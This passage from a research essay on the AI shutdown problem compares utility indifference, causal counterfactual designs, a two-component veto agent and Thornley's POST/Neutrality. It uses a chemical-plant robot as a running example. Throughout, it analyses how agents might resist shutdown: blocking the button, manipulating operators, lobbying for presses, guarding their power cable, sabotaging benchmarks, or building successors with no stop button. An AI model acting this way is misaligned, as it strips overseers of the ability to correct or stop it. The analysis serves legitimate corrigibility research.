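Holtman's agent keeps running after the button is pressed, so its shutdown reward is for work it does later, not for what happens after it stops. The reward still enters the calculation in the same way. When the button is pressed, the agent gets the value of the normal work it has lost, plus the shutdown reward it will actually earn, minus a benchmark. The benchmark is what an agent that pursued only the shutdown reward would earn from the same position.

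Damage to the factory usually lowers the agent's actual earnings and the benchmark equally, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. In one simulation, something was going to destroy the agent's ability to make electric cars at step 10, and the agent could prevent this at step 3 by building one car fewer. It didn't, although an agent with no correction did. But if the agent changed its own shutdown reward, it would act on the wrong goal after a press and earn less than the benchmark, so it has a reason to protect that reward.

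The agent can also gain by lowering the benchmark alone. It could build a device that inspects its internal workings and sabotages electric car production if it finds an agent that pursues only the shutdown reward. The real agent contains the whole combined reward function, so the device goes off only in the imagined world used to calculate the benchmark. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. In Holtman's simulations, the agent built this device and then lobbied for an *earlier* press to collect the extra compensation sooner. In this case, valuing what follows the press does bring back the incentive to cause one. Holtman removes the problem by calculating the benchmark for an agent that looks exactly like the real one, so that no device can distinguish them.

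### Moving the aftermath into the normal goal

To make the agent look after its equipment, Holtman adds a penalty to the *normal* reward. At every step, the agent calculates how much shutdown reward it could earn if it had to switch to that goal immediately. If this is below a minimum (5 in the simulations), the agent loses 10,000. With this penalty, the agent gives up the one car at step 3 and keeps its ability to make electric cars.

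The penalty remains after the cancellation because it is part of the normal reward, which both the pressed and unpressed cases contain. It also counts in the imagined future that the agent uses to calculate its compensation. The penalty's size therefore doesn't depend on when people press the button, and Holtman concludes that the penalty gives the agent no reason to lobby.

It works for the plant robot too. Suppose the robot loses 10,000 whenever S is below 5. Working and blocking the button both leave S at 0, so both incur this penalty. Securing the site is still worth 9, while securing it and also inviting a press is worth 8. So the robot secures the site, leaves the button alone and loses 1 point of N.

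But the designers have to choose the minimum in advance, and the agent doesn't care how far S exceeds it. The robot would give up all the value of its work to raise S from 4.9 to 5, but nothing to raise it from 5 to 8. Holtman discusses a penalty of the same size for changes to the agent's reward function, and warns that if the penalty is too high, the agent may divert a lot of resources into guarding against giant meteorites, or give in to threats that aren't very credible. A penalty for a bad aftermath could have the same effects.

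The penalty also covers only what the shutdown reward measures. Suppose the agent can build a second assembly line, run by a successor that may or may not respond to a stop signal. If both versions cost the same, an agent without the penalty is indifferent between them, but an agent with it chooses the one that stops, because unwanted petrol cars built after someone presses the stop button would count against it. If the successor makes only petrol *engines*, however, the shutdown reward doesn't count them, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to make the successor stoppable. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer successors they can stop anyway, because their plans may change and they may want to give a successor other work.

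It also isn't always clear what should stop when the shutdown button is pressed. Holtman imagines an agent that has founded and subsidized a hobby club where people enjoy building engines for the agent's cars. The agent would probably end the subsidy, but it may have no right to disband the club or to prevent the members from starting another with their own money.

Holtman's conclusion that the agent meets all the requirements assumes that tampering with the button has some downside for the agent, that the agent can preserve its reward function, and that the world is "friendly to the agent's incentive to avoid triggering the penalty term". The conclusion doesn't cover a world that forces the agent below the minimum. Holtman also reports a later finding that an agent can meet every requirement on the list and still lobby for other reasons.

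*Corrigibility Transformation* uses a different method but also leaves the aftermath to the agent's original goal. It lets the agent refuse shutdown without losing anything, scores each action by what it would be worth if the agent did refuse, and adds a small bonus for accepting. Since it can refuse this way, the agent has no reason to give anything up to prevent shutdown by other means, and the bonus leads it to accept. The plant robot would work, accept the press and leave the tanks full, unless its original goal already gave it a reason to drain them. The method therefore requires designers to start with a goal that ensures shutdown does no harm.

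### When caution costs nothing

Carey and Everitt begin with what the human needs. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient, which means that it shuts down whenever the human tells it to.
- It ensures vigilance, which means that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, stopping is better for them than letting the agent continue.
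- It is cautious, which, as before, means that shutting it down is never worse than neutral for the human in expectation.

An agent like this is at least harmless on average. Whenever continuing would be worse for the human than stopping, the human asks it to stop and it does. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is no worse than neutral for the human.

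Their Proposition 16 lists four conditions under which utility indifference produces a slightly weaker form of shutdown instructability, where the agent obeys in every situation that actually arises. Every instruction must have some chance of being given, whatever the agent does. The human must stay vigilant when the agent chooses its first action by E[U_N | unpressed; a1]. Any first action chosen this way must leave the agent able to obey, which rules out the building site where nothing can stop the cranes. Finally, shutdown must be no worse than neutral for the human under *every* policy the agent could follow.

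That last condition guarantees caution whatever the robot does, and the proof establishes caution from it in one line. The chemical plant would meet the condition if people could live with a stopped site and full tanks. If full tanks would poison a river, working without securing the site would break the condition, and that is what the indifferent robot does. So the proposition applies where the aftermath is acceptable whatever the robot does, and in those cases the robot doesn't need to care about the aftermath.

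Carey and Everitt also show that indifference to the button doesn't protect the human's judgment. In their counterexample, the agent manipulates the human for a small benefit, and the human may then fail to ask for shutdown when it is needed. The human's expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutting down would have given 0.

Carey and Everitt's own proposal turns the three conditions into constraints. The agent maximizes reward using only policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. In the plant with the river, the robot may neither work with the tanks full nor block the button, so it secures the site. But to apply the constraints directly, designers would need to know the human's true utility function. As a partial substitute for caution, Carey and Everitt suggest existing methods that favor actions with small or reversible effects. These methods don't require exact knowledge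 of what the human values.

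## Does it help to reason as if nothing could influence the button?

Soares and colleagues suggested counterfactual reasoning to stop an agent from managing the news. The agent would work out how each plan would turn out if something outside the world set the button and nothing the agent or anyone else did could affect it.

### Hearing an alarm and setting one off

Someone who hears a fire alarm in an office should think a fire more likely, which is called conditioning on the alarm. A caretaker who sets off the alarm for a drill is intervening on it, written do(alarm), and learns nothing about fires, although people leave the building in both cases. Carey and Everitt use the standard definition of an intervention, which replaces the rule that normally determines a variable with a constant and leaves all the other rules unchanged. Intervening on the alarm therefore changes what follows from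 it but not what normally causes it.

The difference matters for the agent that builds an arm to press the button after tails. With the arm built, conditioning on an unpressed button rules out tails, so the arm seems to raise the value of the toss from 5 to 10. Under do(unpressed), the coin still lands tails half the time, and the arm pushes at a button that doesn't move. The toss is worth 5 with or without the arm, so the agent won't give up anything to build it. In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong first wrote that causal counterfactuals also allow such devices, but removed the remark after a reader pointed out that only the conditioning version has the problem.

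### Taylor's three-sided die

Carey and Everitt trace the causal version of indifference to Jessica Taylor's 2016 work. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* sets it up with an imaginary three-sided die that the agent never sees. With a tiny probability ε, the die lands on a side that makes a hidden mechanism hold the button up, however hard anyone pushes. With the same probability, it lands on a side that makes a hidden mechanism push the button down. Otherwise, the button works normally.

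The agent gets utility only in the two rare cases. It gets U_N, with weight q, if the mechanism holds the button up, and U_S, with weight 1 − q, if the mechanism pushes it down. Apart from the constant ε, a plan is worth

q × E[U_N | do(unpressed)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(pressed)]

The real chance of a press doesn't appear in this formula. With q = 0.5, the plant robot's options score as follows:

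| Option | Value under do(unpressed) | Value under do(pressed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Secure the site first | 9 | 8k | 4.5 + 4k |
| Block the button | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Secure and invite a press | 8 | 8k | 4 + 4k |

Blocking always scores 0.5 less than working, and inviting a press always scores 0.5 less than just securing the site. So the robot leaves the button alone at every k, and it secures the site once k is above 0.125. An ordinary robot does both only in a narrow range of k, and a robot with utility indifference never secures the site. According to Carey and Everitt, the causal version makes the same improvement by giving the agent a reason to prepare for every instruction it might get and to avoid building successors that would ignore one.

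Taylor expects such an agent to gather resources before the button is pressed and to put off important decisions until afterwards, when it will know which goal to serve.

The designers still have to choose q. A value very close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference, and the agent again neglects what happens after shutdown. At q = 0.99, the plant robot secures the site only if k is above about 12.4. With q fixed at 0.5, the robot prepares as if people pressed the button half the time, even if nobody there has pressed it in ten years.

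*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalizes an idea of Chris Olah's, sets the weight to the actual probability of a press. Under this rule, a plan is optimal if no other plan would score higher when the probability of a press is fixed at the value the first plan produces. For the plant, this gives the same answer as q = 0.5, because securing the site leaves the probability of a press at one half.

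The rule does worse in a ten-step game from the same post. At each step, the agent can make a paperclip, shut down, press the button or destroy it. People press the button at step 8 if the agent has made eight paperclips by then. Without a press, the agent scores a point for each paperclip. With a press, it scores a point for each step it spends shut down. It could score 7 by making seven paperclips and stopping. But according to the discussion under the post, the rule makes it go for ten paperclips with probability 5/9 and shut down immediately with probability 4/9. The chance of a press is then 5/9, and if the agent treats that chance as fixed, both options appear to score about 5.6. It actually averages about 1.1, because it scores 2 when it goes for ten paperclips and provokes a press, and 0 when it shuts down immediately. Its estimate for shutting down immediately is too high because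 it includes a 5/9 chance of a press, even though people won't press the button unless the agent makes paperclips.

### No use for a warning

An agent that plans with do() also ignores signs that a press is coming. In another example from that discussion, someone tosses a coin, the agent makes either a paperclip or a staple, and a press follows if the coin landed heads. Paperclips have value only after a press and staples only without one. The agent can see the coin, but it always makes whichever item is worth more, because it treats the button as set from outside and so learns nothing about it from the coin. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, which arrives at the same idea independently, describes an agent that ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off only when the press happens.

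Reasoning as if nothing could influence the button has a serious drawback if the agent is supposed to leave things in good order. With q = 0.5 and k = 0.1, the causal plant robot scores working at 5 and securing the site at 4.9. Suppose the site manager announces at ten in the morning that the button will be pressed at noon. An ordinary robot with the same k would expect 0.8 from securing the site and 0 from carrying on, so it would start draining the tanks. The causal robot's scores would still be 5 and 4.9, so it would keep working and the tanks would still be full at noon.

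The discussion also requires a solution to make the agent react to the precursors of a shutdown and limit the damage, without trying to influence whether the button is pressed. Taylor knew of a version that does this but isn't reflectively consistent, which roughly means the agent would not endorse its own decision rule on reflection.

### Two components, each with a veto

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell use the same two counterfactuals but assign each to a separate component of the agent instead of averaging them. The work component maximizes U_N under do(unpressed), and the shutdown component maximizes U_S under do(pressed). The two must agree on an action at every step, and if either vetoes, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both components reason extremely well and can make binding contracts.

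They make three claims about this agent:

- The components bet all their influence on the button. The work component plans as if a press were impossible, so by its own reckoning it loses nothing by promising to follow the shutdown component after one. The shutdown component makes the opposite promise just as cheaply. Once the state of the button is known, the agent therefore pursues either U_N or U_S wholeheartedly.
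- Before that, the agent does nothing that either component ranks below the default. It would not normally build a successor that pursues U_N come what may, since U_S would suffer.
- The agent doesn't try to manipulate the button, because neither component plans as if anything could affect it.

Wentworth and Lorell are least confident of the claim about manipulation. They think the agent might still gain a motive to influence the button, for instance by betting with outsiders who have normal beliefs about it.

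Suppose that in the plant, doing nothing is worth 0 to the work component and 4k to the shutdown component. Working or blocking the button leaves the site at 0, so the shutdown component vetoes both. Securing the site gives the components 9 and 8k, and inviting a press as well gives them 8 and 8k. Both options beat the default. The work component scores higher if the robot only secures the site, and the shutdown component scores the same either way, so the robot secures the site without inviting a press.

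It does so for every positive k. The shutdown component compares values of U_S only with other values of U_S, so nobody has to decide how much a tidy site is worth relative to a finished plant.

Now suppose the site was an empty field before the robot arrived, and doing nothing is worth 10k to the shutdown component. Even a plant with drained tanks is worse than a field, so the shutdown component vetoes all four options and the robot does nothing. Wentworth and Lorell recognize this danger. Doing nothing is the obvious safe default, but it lets the agent act only if some action scores better on U_S than doing nothing. That condition is hard to meet when U_S is about leaving the world safe, since most useful work creates some new hazard.

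A commenter raised a related worry about investments. Suppose an action costs 1 now and earns 10 at every later step. A component that assumes the agent will be off before the earnings arrive counts only the cost and vetoes the action. Wentworth replied that U_S is a different utility function and needn't count these gains and losses at all. That is true, but the result then depends on how the designers write U_S. They could prevent such vetoes by having U_S reward the long-run success of the original project. But the shutdown component would then favor a successor that finishes the building and has no button, so it would have no reason to veto one. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this when they say that the agent may build a successor devoted to U_N if doing so doesn't reduce U_S.

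### How much work does the bargaining do?

The components still have to agree on one of the options that neither has vetoed. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the work component. In the plant, with the default at 4k, this could undo some of the preparation. If the components can agree to act at random, the work component can hold out for a coin toss between working and securing the site. The coin toss is worth 9.5 to the work component and 4k to the shutdown component, which is no worse than the default. But it leaves the tanks full half the time. Another commenter pointed out that either component could threaten to veto everything until it got a bigger share.

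In *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, A.H. (2024) tried a standard bargaining rule that picks the option with the highest product of the two sides' utilities. If disobeying a press scores 0 on U_S, the product is 0, so the agent obeys. But the product is a single utility function, so the agent has the same reason to influence the button as an ordinary agent, unless it happens to value being stopped and carrying on equally.

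Wentworth replied that A.H. had left out the do() operations, and that these are what remove the incentive to manipulate the button. Taylor's agent supports this, because it also leaves the button alone but involves no bargaining. The vetoes remove the dependence on k, but they may paralyze the agent.

### Four objections

One critic of the proposal described a lottery that the agent has been entered in and can't leave. The lottery has three equally likely scenarios. In the first, people press the button, and in the second, they don't. Both are worth 0 to both components. In the third, the agent wins control of the button, which is worth 6 to the work component and −6 to the shutdown component. The components have to decide what to do with the button if they win.

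If the components evaluate plans by conditioning, a plan to press the button after winning gives the work component 0, because the only unpressed scenario is the dull one. The shutdown component gets −3, the average of 0 and −6. A plan to leave the button unpressed after winning gives the work component 3 and the shutdown component 0. Both do better under the second plan, so they would agree to control the button. But under do(), each component averages over all three scenarios with the button fixed, so the work component gets 2 and the shutdown component gets −2 whatever the plan. Wentworth made this point in reply, and the critic agreed that the argument had assumed conditioning.

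Taylor's objection about bets is harder to answer. The agent plans as if the state of the button had nothing to do with whether people meant to press it. Suppose that people mean to press it half the time and always succeed. A stranger offers to pay the agent 2 if the button's state differs from what people intended, and the agent must pay 1 if they match. The agent expects them to differ half the time, so it values the bet at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Both components accept, and the agent loses 1 every time. One suggested fix is to add a component that is indifferent to what the agent does and only tries to make money on the agent's internal bets, using ordinary beliefs. Nobody in the discussion could say whether this component would bring back a motive to influence the button.

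Taylor's other objection is more serious. Under do(unpressed), the agent imagines people pushing a button that won't go down. They would then try something else, such as bombs in Taylor's example. The agent therefore has a reason to stop them from doing so, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically.

The plant robot has the same reason to guard its power cable. Suppose the staff try the button half the time, and cut the power if nothing happens. Once the site is secure, the work component expects to lose 9 in half of all cases, so it would give up as much as 4.5 to protect the cable. The shutdown component assumes that the button worked and that nobody went near the cable, so it has no reason to object unless the guarding spoils the site. Cutting the power is also a way to stop the robot, so guarding the cable breaches neutrality, and this happens whether or not the robot cares about the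 aftermath. Taylor considers telling people not to use other means when the button fails, but calls that brittle and unrealistic.

The remaining objection is that, in a model where the button can be pressed at only one moment, the shutdown component would accept a successor that checks the button once and never again. An agent that works for weeks could build such a successor on its first day and be unstoppable from the second. Wentworth and Lorell's extension to many steps addresses this by adding a component for each time the button could first be pressed. The component for Thursday plans as if the button will stay up until Thursday and then go down, so it vetoes a successor that stops checking on Monday.

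The extra components make paralysis more likely, though. Suppose the tanks have to be full on Thursday for a test, and a site with full tanks is worse than the default. Thursday's component then rules out the test. A cleaner site on Friday would count in the work component, but it can't offset the loss in Thursday's component, which is calculated as if the robot were certain to be off by then.

### Nobody looks after the button

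Wentworth and Lorell say their design doesn't try to make the agent maintain the button or protect the people who operate it. If the agent's work kills the operators as a side effect, neither component has a reason to prevent this just to keep the button usable. The shutdown component wouldn't veto removing the button, since it plans as if the button will be pressed anyway.

So if the plant robot could save 0.1 by using the button's cable for its own wiring, the components would get 9.1 and 8k, and both would agree. As with Carey's compensated system, this doesn't violate neutrality, but nobody could stop the robot afterwards.

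The agent does want to read the button correctly, because each component's influence depends entirely on the reading. This doesn't help the operators much, since a button locked in a vault, surrounded by sensors and with no people nearby, would serve both components very well.

Carey and Everitt add that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to keep people properly informed. If the plant robot discovers a slow leak, telling the staff might lead them to press the button, but the robot plans as if nothing could influence the button. It would report the leak only if U_N or U_S gave it some other reason.

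### Preparing for a stop that nobody decided on

Taylor blames both the bad bets and the resistance on the agent planning with strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. Those beliefs should also distort how it prepares for the aftermath. This last point is an inference from how do() works, and Taylor doesn't make it.

People usually press a stop button for a reason, but under do(pressed) the button is pressed without one. The agent therefore prepares for a press on what is probably an ordinary day, when nothing is leaking and nobody is alarmed.

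Suppose the plant leaks on 1 day in 100, but 9 out of 10 actual presses happen during a leak. The robot has time to install either a faster drain or a gas seal. After a press on a day without a leak, the drain is worth 8 and the seal 3. After a press during a leak, the drain is worth 2 and the seal 8. Under do(pressed), the chance of a leak is still 1 in 100, so the robot values the drain at 7.94 and the seal at 3.05, and installs the drain. Averaged over actual presses, the drain is worth 2.6 and the seal 7.5. The robot prepares for the wrong emergency even though it cares about the right thing and is neutral about the button. After a press, it can see the leak and choose its last action accordingly, but it can't use the seal because it didn't install one.

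Conditioning on a press would get this right, since a press is good evidence of a leak, but it would also lead the robot to manage the news again. Designers could instead give the robot a fixed list of emergencies, weighted by how often each has led to a press at other plants. The robot couldn't influence those weights, but they would be only as reliable as the plants' records, and a new kind of plant might have no records to draw on.

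### Intervening on people instead of the button

*Stop button* applies the intervention to whether a person tries to press the button, rather than to the button itself. It sums two terms. The first is high if the button goes down and the AI shuts off, say within a minute, in the counterfactual where a person tries to press it. The second is the AI's original utility in the counterfactual where nobody tries.

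This gives the AI a reason to keep the button working. If a person tried to press it and couldn't, the shutdown term would be low, so the AI would do badly by blocking or removing it. The AI also has a reason to keep people alive, because dead people can't try to press the button. According to the post, the AI might take this too far by constantly watching people for signs that they want it shut down or, at worst, by keeping them alive in conditions worse than death.

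The post scores a series of scenarios on both terms. In one, an AI that is turning the world into paperclips stops when people press the button, but its drones carry on and kill everyone. This scenario still scores high on both terms. The shutdown term measures only whether the AI itself stopped, as in the simplest U_S on the building site. The post describes the scheme as unstable under delegation and suggests adding an impact measure, a penalty for side effects, but doesn't work one out. The plant robot would do no better under this scheme. It would leave the button alone, but it would also leave the tanks full unless the designers replaced the shutdown term with one that scored the site as well.

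In the discussion below the post, Soares pointed out that the AI has a positive reason not to connect its successors to the button. It could build a copy of itself without a button and then press its own button, which would let it do well on both terms.

Soares also objected that the AI would meet a different world from the one it trained in. During training, the designers fix whether people want to stop the AI, whatever it does, but real people react to what it does. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, a follow-up by the same author, restates the problem with an AI that orders food for a meetup. In training, what people say they want is always good evidence of what the AI should bring. After deployment, people object to a dish just after the AI suggests it. After a few such coincidences, the AI would do better to conclude that its suggestions cause the objections.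 The objections would then no longer be evidence of what it should bring, so it would have no reason to respect them.

The author accepts this for tasks that need continual feedback but thinks it may not apply to a stop button, because the AI shuts off at the first sign that someone wants it to, before it has seen much of how people react. This defense works only if the shutdown is quick. If a robot takes two days to drain a chemical plant, people will tell it during that time that it has opened the wrong valve or should leave a pump running, so it will have plenty of time to notice that they are responding to what it does.

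## Do preferences only between same-length trajectories stay neutral when the aftermath counts?

Utility indifference and the causal designs let an agent compare being stopped with carrying on, but are meant to keep that comparison from affecting what it does. Thornley instead proposes an agent that doesn't make the comparison.

"Preference" here describes only behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Suppose a customer in an ice cream shop chooses at random between pistachio and mint. The next day the shop also has mint with chocolate chips. The customer always chooses this over plain mint, but still chooses at random between it and pistachio. If the customer had valued pistachio and mint exactly equally, they would now choose mint with chocolate chips over pistachio. Thornley calls a lack of preference that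 persists when one option is improved a preferential gap, and preferences that contain gaps are incomplete.

Thornley's condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories in which it is shut down after the same number of timesteps.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories in which it is shut down after different numbers of timesteps.

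The customer's gap has limits, since enough raisins in the mint would make the customer prefer pistachio. A POST-agent's gaps have no such limits, so no improvement to a long trajectory, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a short one. This avoids the problem in the Second Theorem, because the fact-discovering agent can now lack a preference in all 36 pairings of a short trajectory with a long one. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell object that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences.

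### From POST to allowing shutdown

In practice, an agent can make some shutdown times more likely than others, but it can rarely choose the exact time. Thornley argues that a competent agent will give every possible trajectory length a nonzero probability, whatever it does, because no later evidence could raise a probability of zero.

The agent's options are therefore "same-length lotteries", which all give positive probability to the same set of lengths, though the probabilities can differ greatly. For example, two options are same-length lotteries if one has a 0.99 chance of shutdown at the first timestep, the other has a 0.01 chance, and each gives the remaining probability to the second timestep. The agent can have preferences between such options, so POST doesn't force it to choose at random whether to resist shutdown.

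Thornley extends POST to lotteries by showing that an agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries if it satisfies POST and three other conditions. First, the agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Second, its preferences are never circular. Third, if it has any preference between lotteries whose lengths partly overlap, it also prefers an option that is sufficiently likely to turn out better and never turns out worse.

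The first condition rules out preferences between lotteries that have no lengths in common. The other two rule out preferences between lotteries whose lengths partly overlap. Thornley shows this with an example that has six options and three equally likely states of the world, where the agent ranks trajectories of the same length by how much money they make.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
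|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

A makes more money than B in two states. In the third, their trajectories have different lengths, so the agent has no preference between them. The same is true of B compared with C, and so on through F compared with A. If doing better in two states out of three were enough for a preference, the agent would prefer A to B, B to C and eventually F to A, so its preferences would be circular. Thornley notes that with a stricter threshold than two out of three, a longer table produces the same problem.

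In the ice cream shop, a wheel now decides which flavor the customer gets, and the customer has no preference between the flavors on it. The server offers to make one flavor more likely for a dollar. The customer should refuse, since it would be strange to pay for that change without preferring any of the flavors. Thornley expects competent agents to follow the general rule that if they lack a preference between several lotteries, they prefer not to pay to shift probability between them. Ordinary training should encourage this, since a coffee-fetching robot that paid the barista to choose a particular one of two identical cups would be wasting its user's money.

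These conditions imply Neutrality. If the agent likes one same-length lottery, X, at least as much as another, Y, given each possible length, and prefers X given at least one length, then it reliably chooses X. To prove this, Thornley splits each lottery into parts by length. The agent has no preference between parts of X with different lengths, so moving from X to Y would mean accepting something worse only to shift probability between parts it doesn't rank.

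Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it resists, it has one fewer paperclip at the first timestep but is much more likely to run for longer.

| Option | If it runs for 1 timestep | If it runs for 2 timesteps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

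An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist. A neutral agent compares 1 with 0, then 3 with 2, and allows shutdown.

To generalize from this example, Thornley needs a premise called ReSIC ("Resisting Shutdown is Costly"). It holds if, for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is an available way of allowing shutdown that has the same possible trajectory lengths, is no worse given any of them, and is better given at least one. An agent that satisfies Neutrality then prefers that way of allowing shutdown. Thornley also assumes that the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one. So whenever ReSIC holds, the agent doesn't resist shutdown.

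### Trading one length against another

Neutrality doesn't settle the choice when one option is better if the agent is shut down early and the other is better if it keeps running. Suppose an agent that manages someone's money can add $1 to the account now, or invest and add $3 at the next timestep if it is still running. Investing is worse by $1 if the agent is stopped early and better by $2 if it isn't. The agent at the chemical plant faces the same kind of choice, because draining the tanks makes its work less valuable if nobody presses the button but improves the site if somebody does.

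Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l)

Here X_l is what the agent expects from X given that the trajectory has length l, and u_l is the utility function for trajectories of that length. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length given its choice. The neutral agent leaves those probabilities out, so it chooses as an ordinary agent would if it were certain it couldn't affect them. Thornley points out that the neutral agent doesn't need to believe it can't affect them, since it can know how to avoid shutdown and still not care about doing so.

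The money example shows how the proof works. Each option can be written as a pair of values, the first for a short run and the second for a long one. Investing is (0, 3) and taking the dollar is (1, 1). By Neutrality, the agent prefers investing to a lottery worth (0, 2.5) in which both lengths are equally likely. If a unit of utility counts the same at both lengths, the agent is indifferent between (0, 2.5) and (1.25, 1.25), because the second only moves 1.25 units from the long run to the short one. By Neutrality again, it prefers (1.25, 1.25) to (1, 1). So if its preferences are transitive, it prefers investing to taking the dollar.

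### Adding what comes after shutdown

Thornley's worked examples count only what the agent achieves before shutdown. To value the aftermath too, we can add a description of what the agent leaves behind to each trajectory, as in ⟨5, 4, shutdown; tanks drained⟩. This entry affects the trajectory's value but not its length, which we still measure up to shutdown. If we measured length until the agent's effects died away, a trajectory that left a site leaking and one that left it drained might differ in length even if people pressed the button at the same moment. The agent would then have no preference between them.

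Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, which lets a neutral agent protect itself from accidents. In one example, a trash-collecting robot knows it will receive the signal at timestep 5. It can cross a busy road immediately, with a 50 percent chance of being disabled, or wait one timestep for the traffic to clear. Crossing immediately is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 3. The signal comes at the same time in every case, so the trajectories have the same length and the robot can compare them. It therefore waits. The plant robot could likewise take care not to fall into a tank it is draining. But designers would have to count every channel people might use to stop the robot as a shutdown signal. If only the button's signal counted, the robot could treat a person unplugging it as an accident to avoid.

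A slow shutdown makes this definition harder to apply. Suppose the signal comes on Monday and draining the tanks takes until Wednesday. If length is measured up to the signal, the robot can prefer finishing the job to abandoning it, but it could also stretch the work out until Friday without violating POST. If length is measured until the machine is off, the robot is neutral about how long the draining takes, and it also has no preference between stopping on Monday with full tanks and stopping on Wednesday with empty ones.

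### Which premises survive?

POST lets an agent care about what happens after shutdown. Thornley says that a POST-agent can have almost any preferences between same-length trajectories, as long as resisting shutdown still means giving up something the agent values in nearly all situations. Thornley thinks that in practice this condition excludes only agents that value resistance for its own sake.

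But once the aftermath counts, the gaps between different lengths have to hold despite much larger differences in outcome. Suppose a crane is holding a load over a path at noon and will have set it down by five past. A neutral robot doesn't prefer being stopped at five past to being stopped at noon. It has a reason to shout at people to get off the path, because this improves the outcome if the stop comes at noon. It has no reason to ask whoever is about to press the shutdown button to wait five minutes, because that only changes when it stops. A good foreman would do both. Whether training can produce gaps this wide is an open question. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to have gaps between lengths, but scored them only on what they had achieved by shutdown.

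The conditions that extend POST to lotteries concern the pattern of the agent's preferences, whatever they are about. The circle of six options would work just as well if the table listed grades of cleanliness instead of dollars. The rule against accepting losses to make shifts also carries over, except that a worse aftermath now counts as a loss too. The proof of Neutrality therefore still holds. The robot won't accept worse work or a worse aftermath, at any given length, merely to change when it stops.

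ReSIC is less secure. Thornley expects it to hold almost always, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could otherwise spend on what it values. That argument works only if the resources spent on resistance do nothing else the agent values. The more the agent cares about what it leaves behind, the easier it is for a single action to both resist shutdown and achieve something the agent values. For example, the only way to seal a leaking tank might be to pour concrete that also covers the shutdown button.

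Successor agents also cast doubt on this premise. Thornley has acknowledged in an online discussion that POST by itself doesn't guarantee that an agent won't build other agents, if doing so looks good enough given each possible trajectory length. Thornley offers two reassurances. The first is that an agent can easily copy itself, and its copies will be neutral too, whereas making a capable agent that isn't neutral would be difficult. The second is that a neutral agent won't give anything up to hide what it is building just to avoid an early shutdown, so people should be able to notice and intervene. But while an agent that values only achievements before shutdown gains nothing from what its successors do afterwards, if it also values the building's later progress, their work counts at every trajectory length.

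### The plant robot under Neutrality+

In the original plant example, ReSIC holds. Blocking the button is worse than simply working if nobody presses it, and no better if somebody does. There are two lengths, one for a press and one for no press. If a unit of utility counts the same at both, the robot's options compare as follows:

| Option | If nobody presses | If somebody presses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
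| Work | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Secure the site first | 9 | 8k | 9 + 8k |
| Block the button | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Secure and invite a press | 8 | 8k | 8 + 8k |

The robot secures the site whenever k exceeds 1/8. It never blocks the button, because blocking is always worth 1 less than working, and it never invites a press, because inviting one is always worth 1 less than only securing the site. Caring more about the aftermath makes the robot prepare more but gives it no reason to prevent or cause shutdown. Utility indifference would have cancelled the entries in the third column, but here nothing compensates the robot for leaving a bad site behind.

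The sums are twice the averages from Taylor's causal design with q = 0.5, so the two robots make the same choices here. Their choices can differ when a press is evidence of something else. Taylor's robot chooses as if something outside the world had set the button, while the neutral robot estimates what is likely to be true given that it stops at a certain time. The neutral robot therefore correctly installs the gas seal at the plant where most presses happen during a leak.

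The robot also turns down the stranger's bet about the button, because it would lose whether or not anyone pressed the button. And it has little reason to guard its power cable. If the button works and nobody has pressed it, probably nobody wants to stop the robot, so nobody is likely to try to cut its power.

Despite these advantages, conditioning on the length again gives the robot a reason to manage the news. Thornley accepts this, but expects the resources needed to arrange such schemes in advance to discourage most of them.

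### What decides how much the robot prepares?

Adding utilities across trajectory lengths requires a common unit, and the agent's preferences within each length don't provide one. They determine how much better a drained site is than a half-drained one if people press the button, but not how that difference compares with a difference in the finished plant if nobody presses it. A POST-agent can't compare these differences directly because they belong to trajectories of different lengths.

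Thornley's solution, adapted from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is to compare mixtures. Offer the plant robot two gambles, each with a 50 percent chance of a press:

- In the first, the tanks are drained if somebody presses, and the plant is worth 2 if nobody does.
- In the second, the tanks are full if somebody presses, and the plant is worth 10 if nobody does.

Both gambles include both lengths, so the robot can have a preference between them. If it is indifferent, draining the tanks is worth the same to it as raising the plant's value from 2 to 10. Trainers can aim for this indifference by teaching the robot to choose at random between the two gambles and to reliably pick whichever one they improve. Thornley proves that, given transitivity and a weak independence condition, a single indifference of this kind fixes the exchange rate for every other comparison between the two lengths, so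 it doesn't matter which pair of gambles trainers use.

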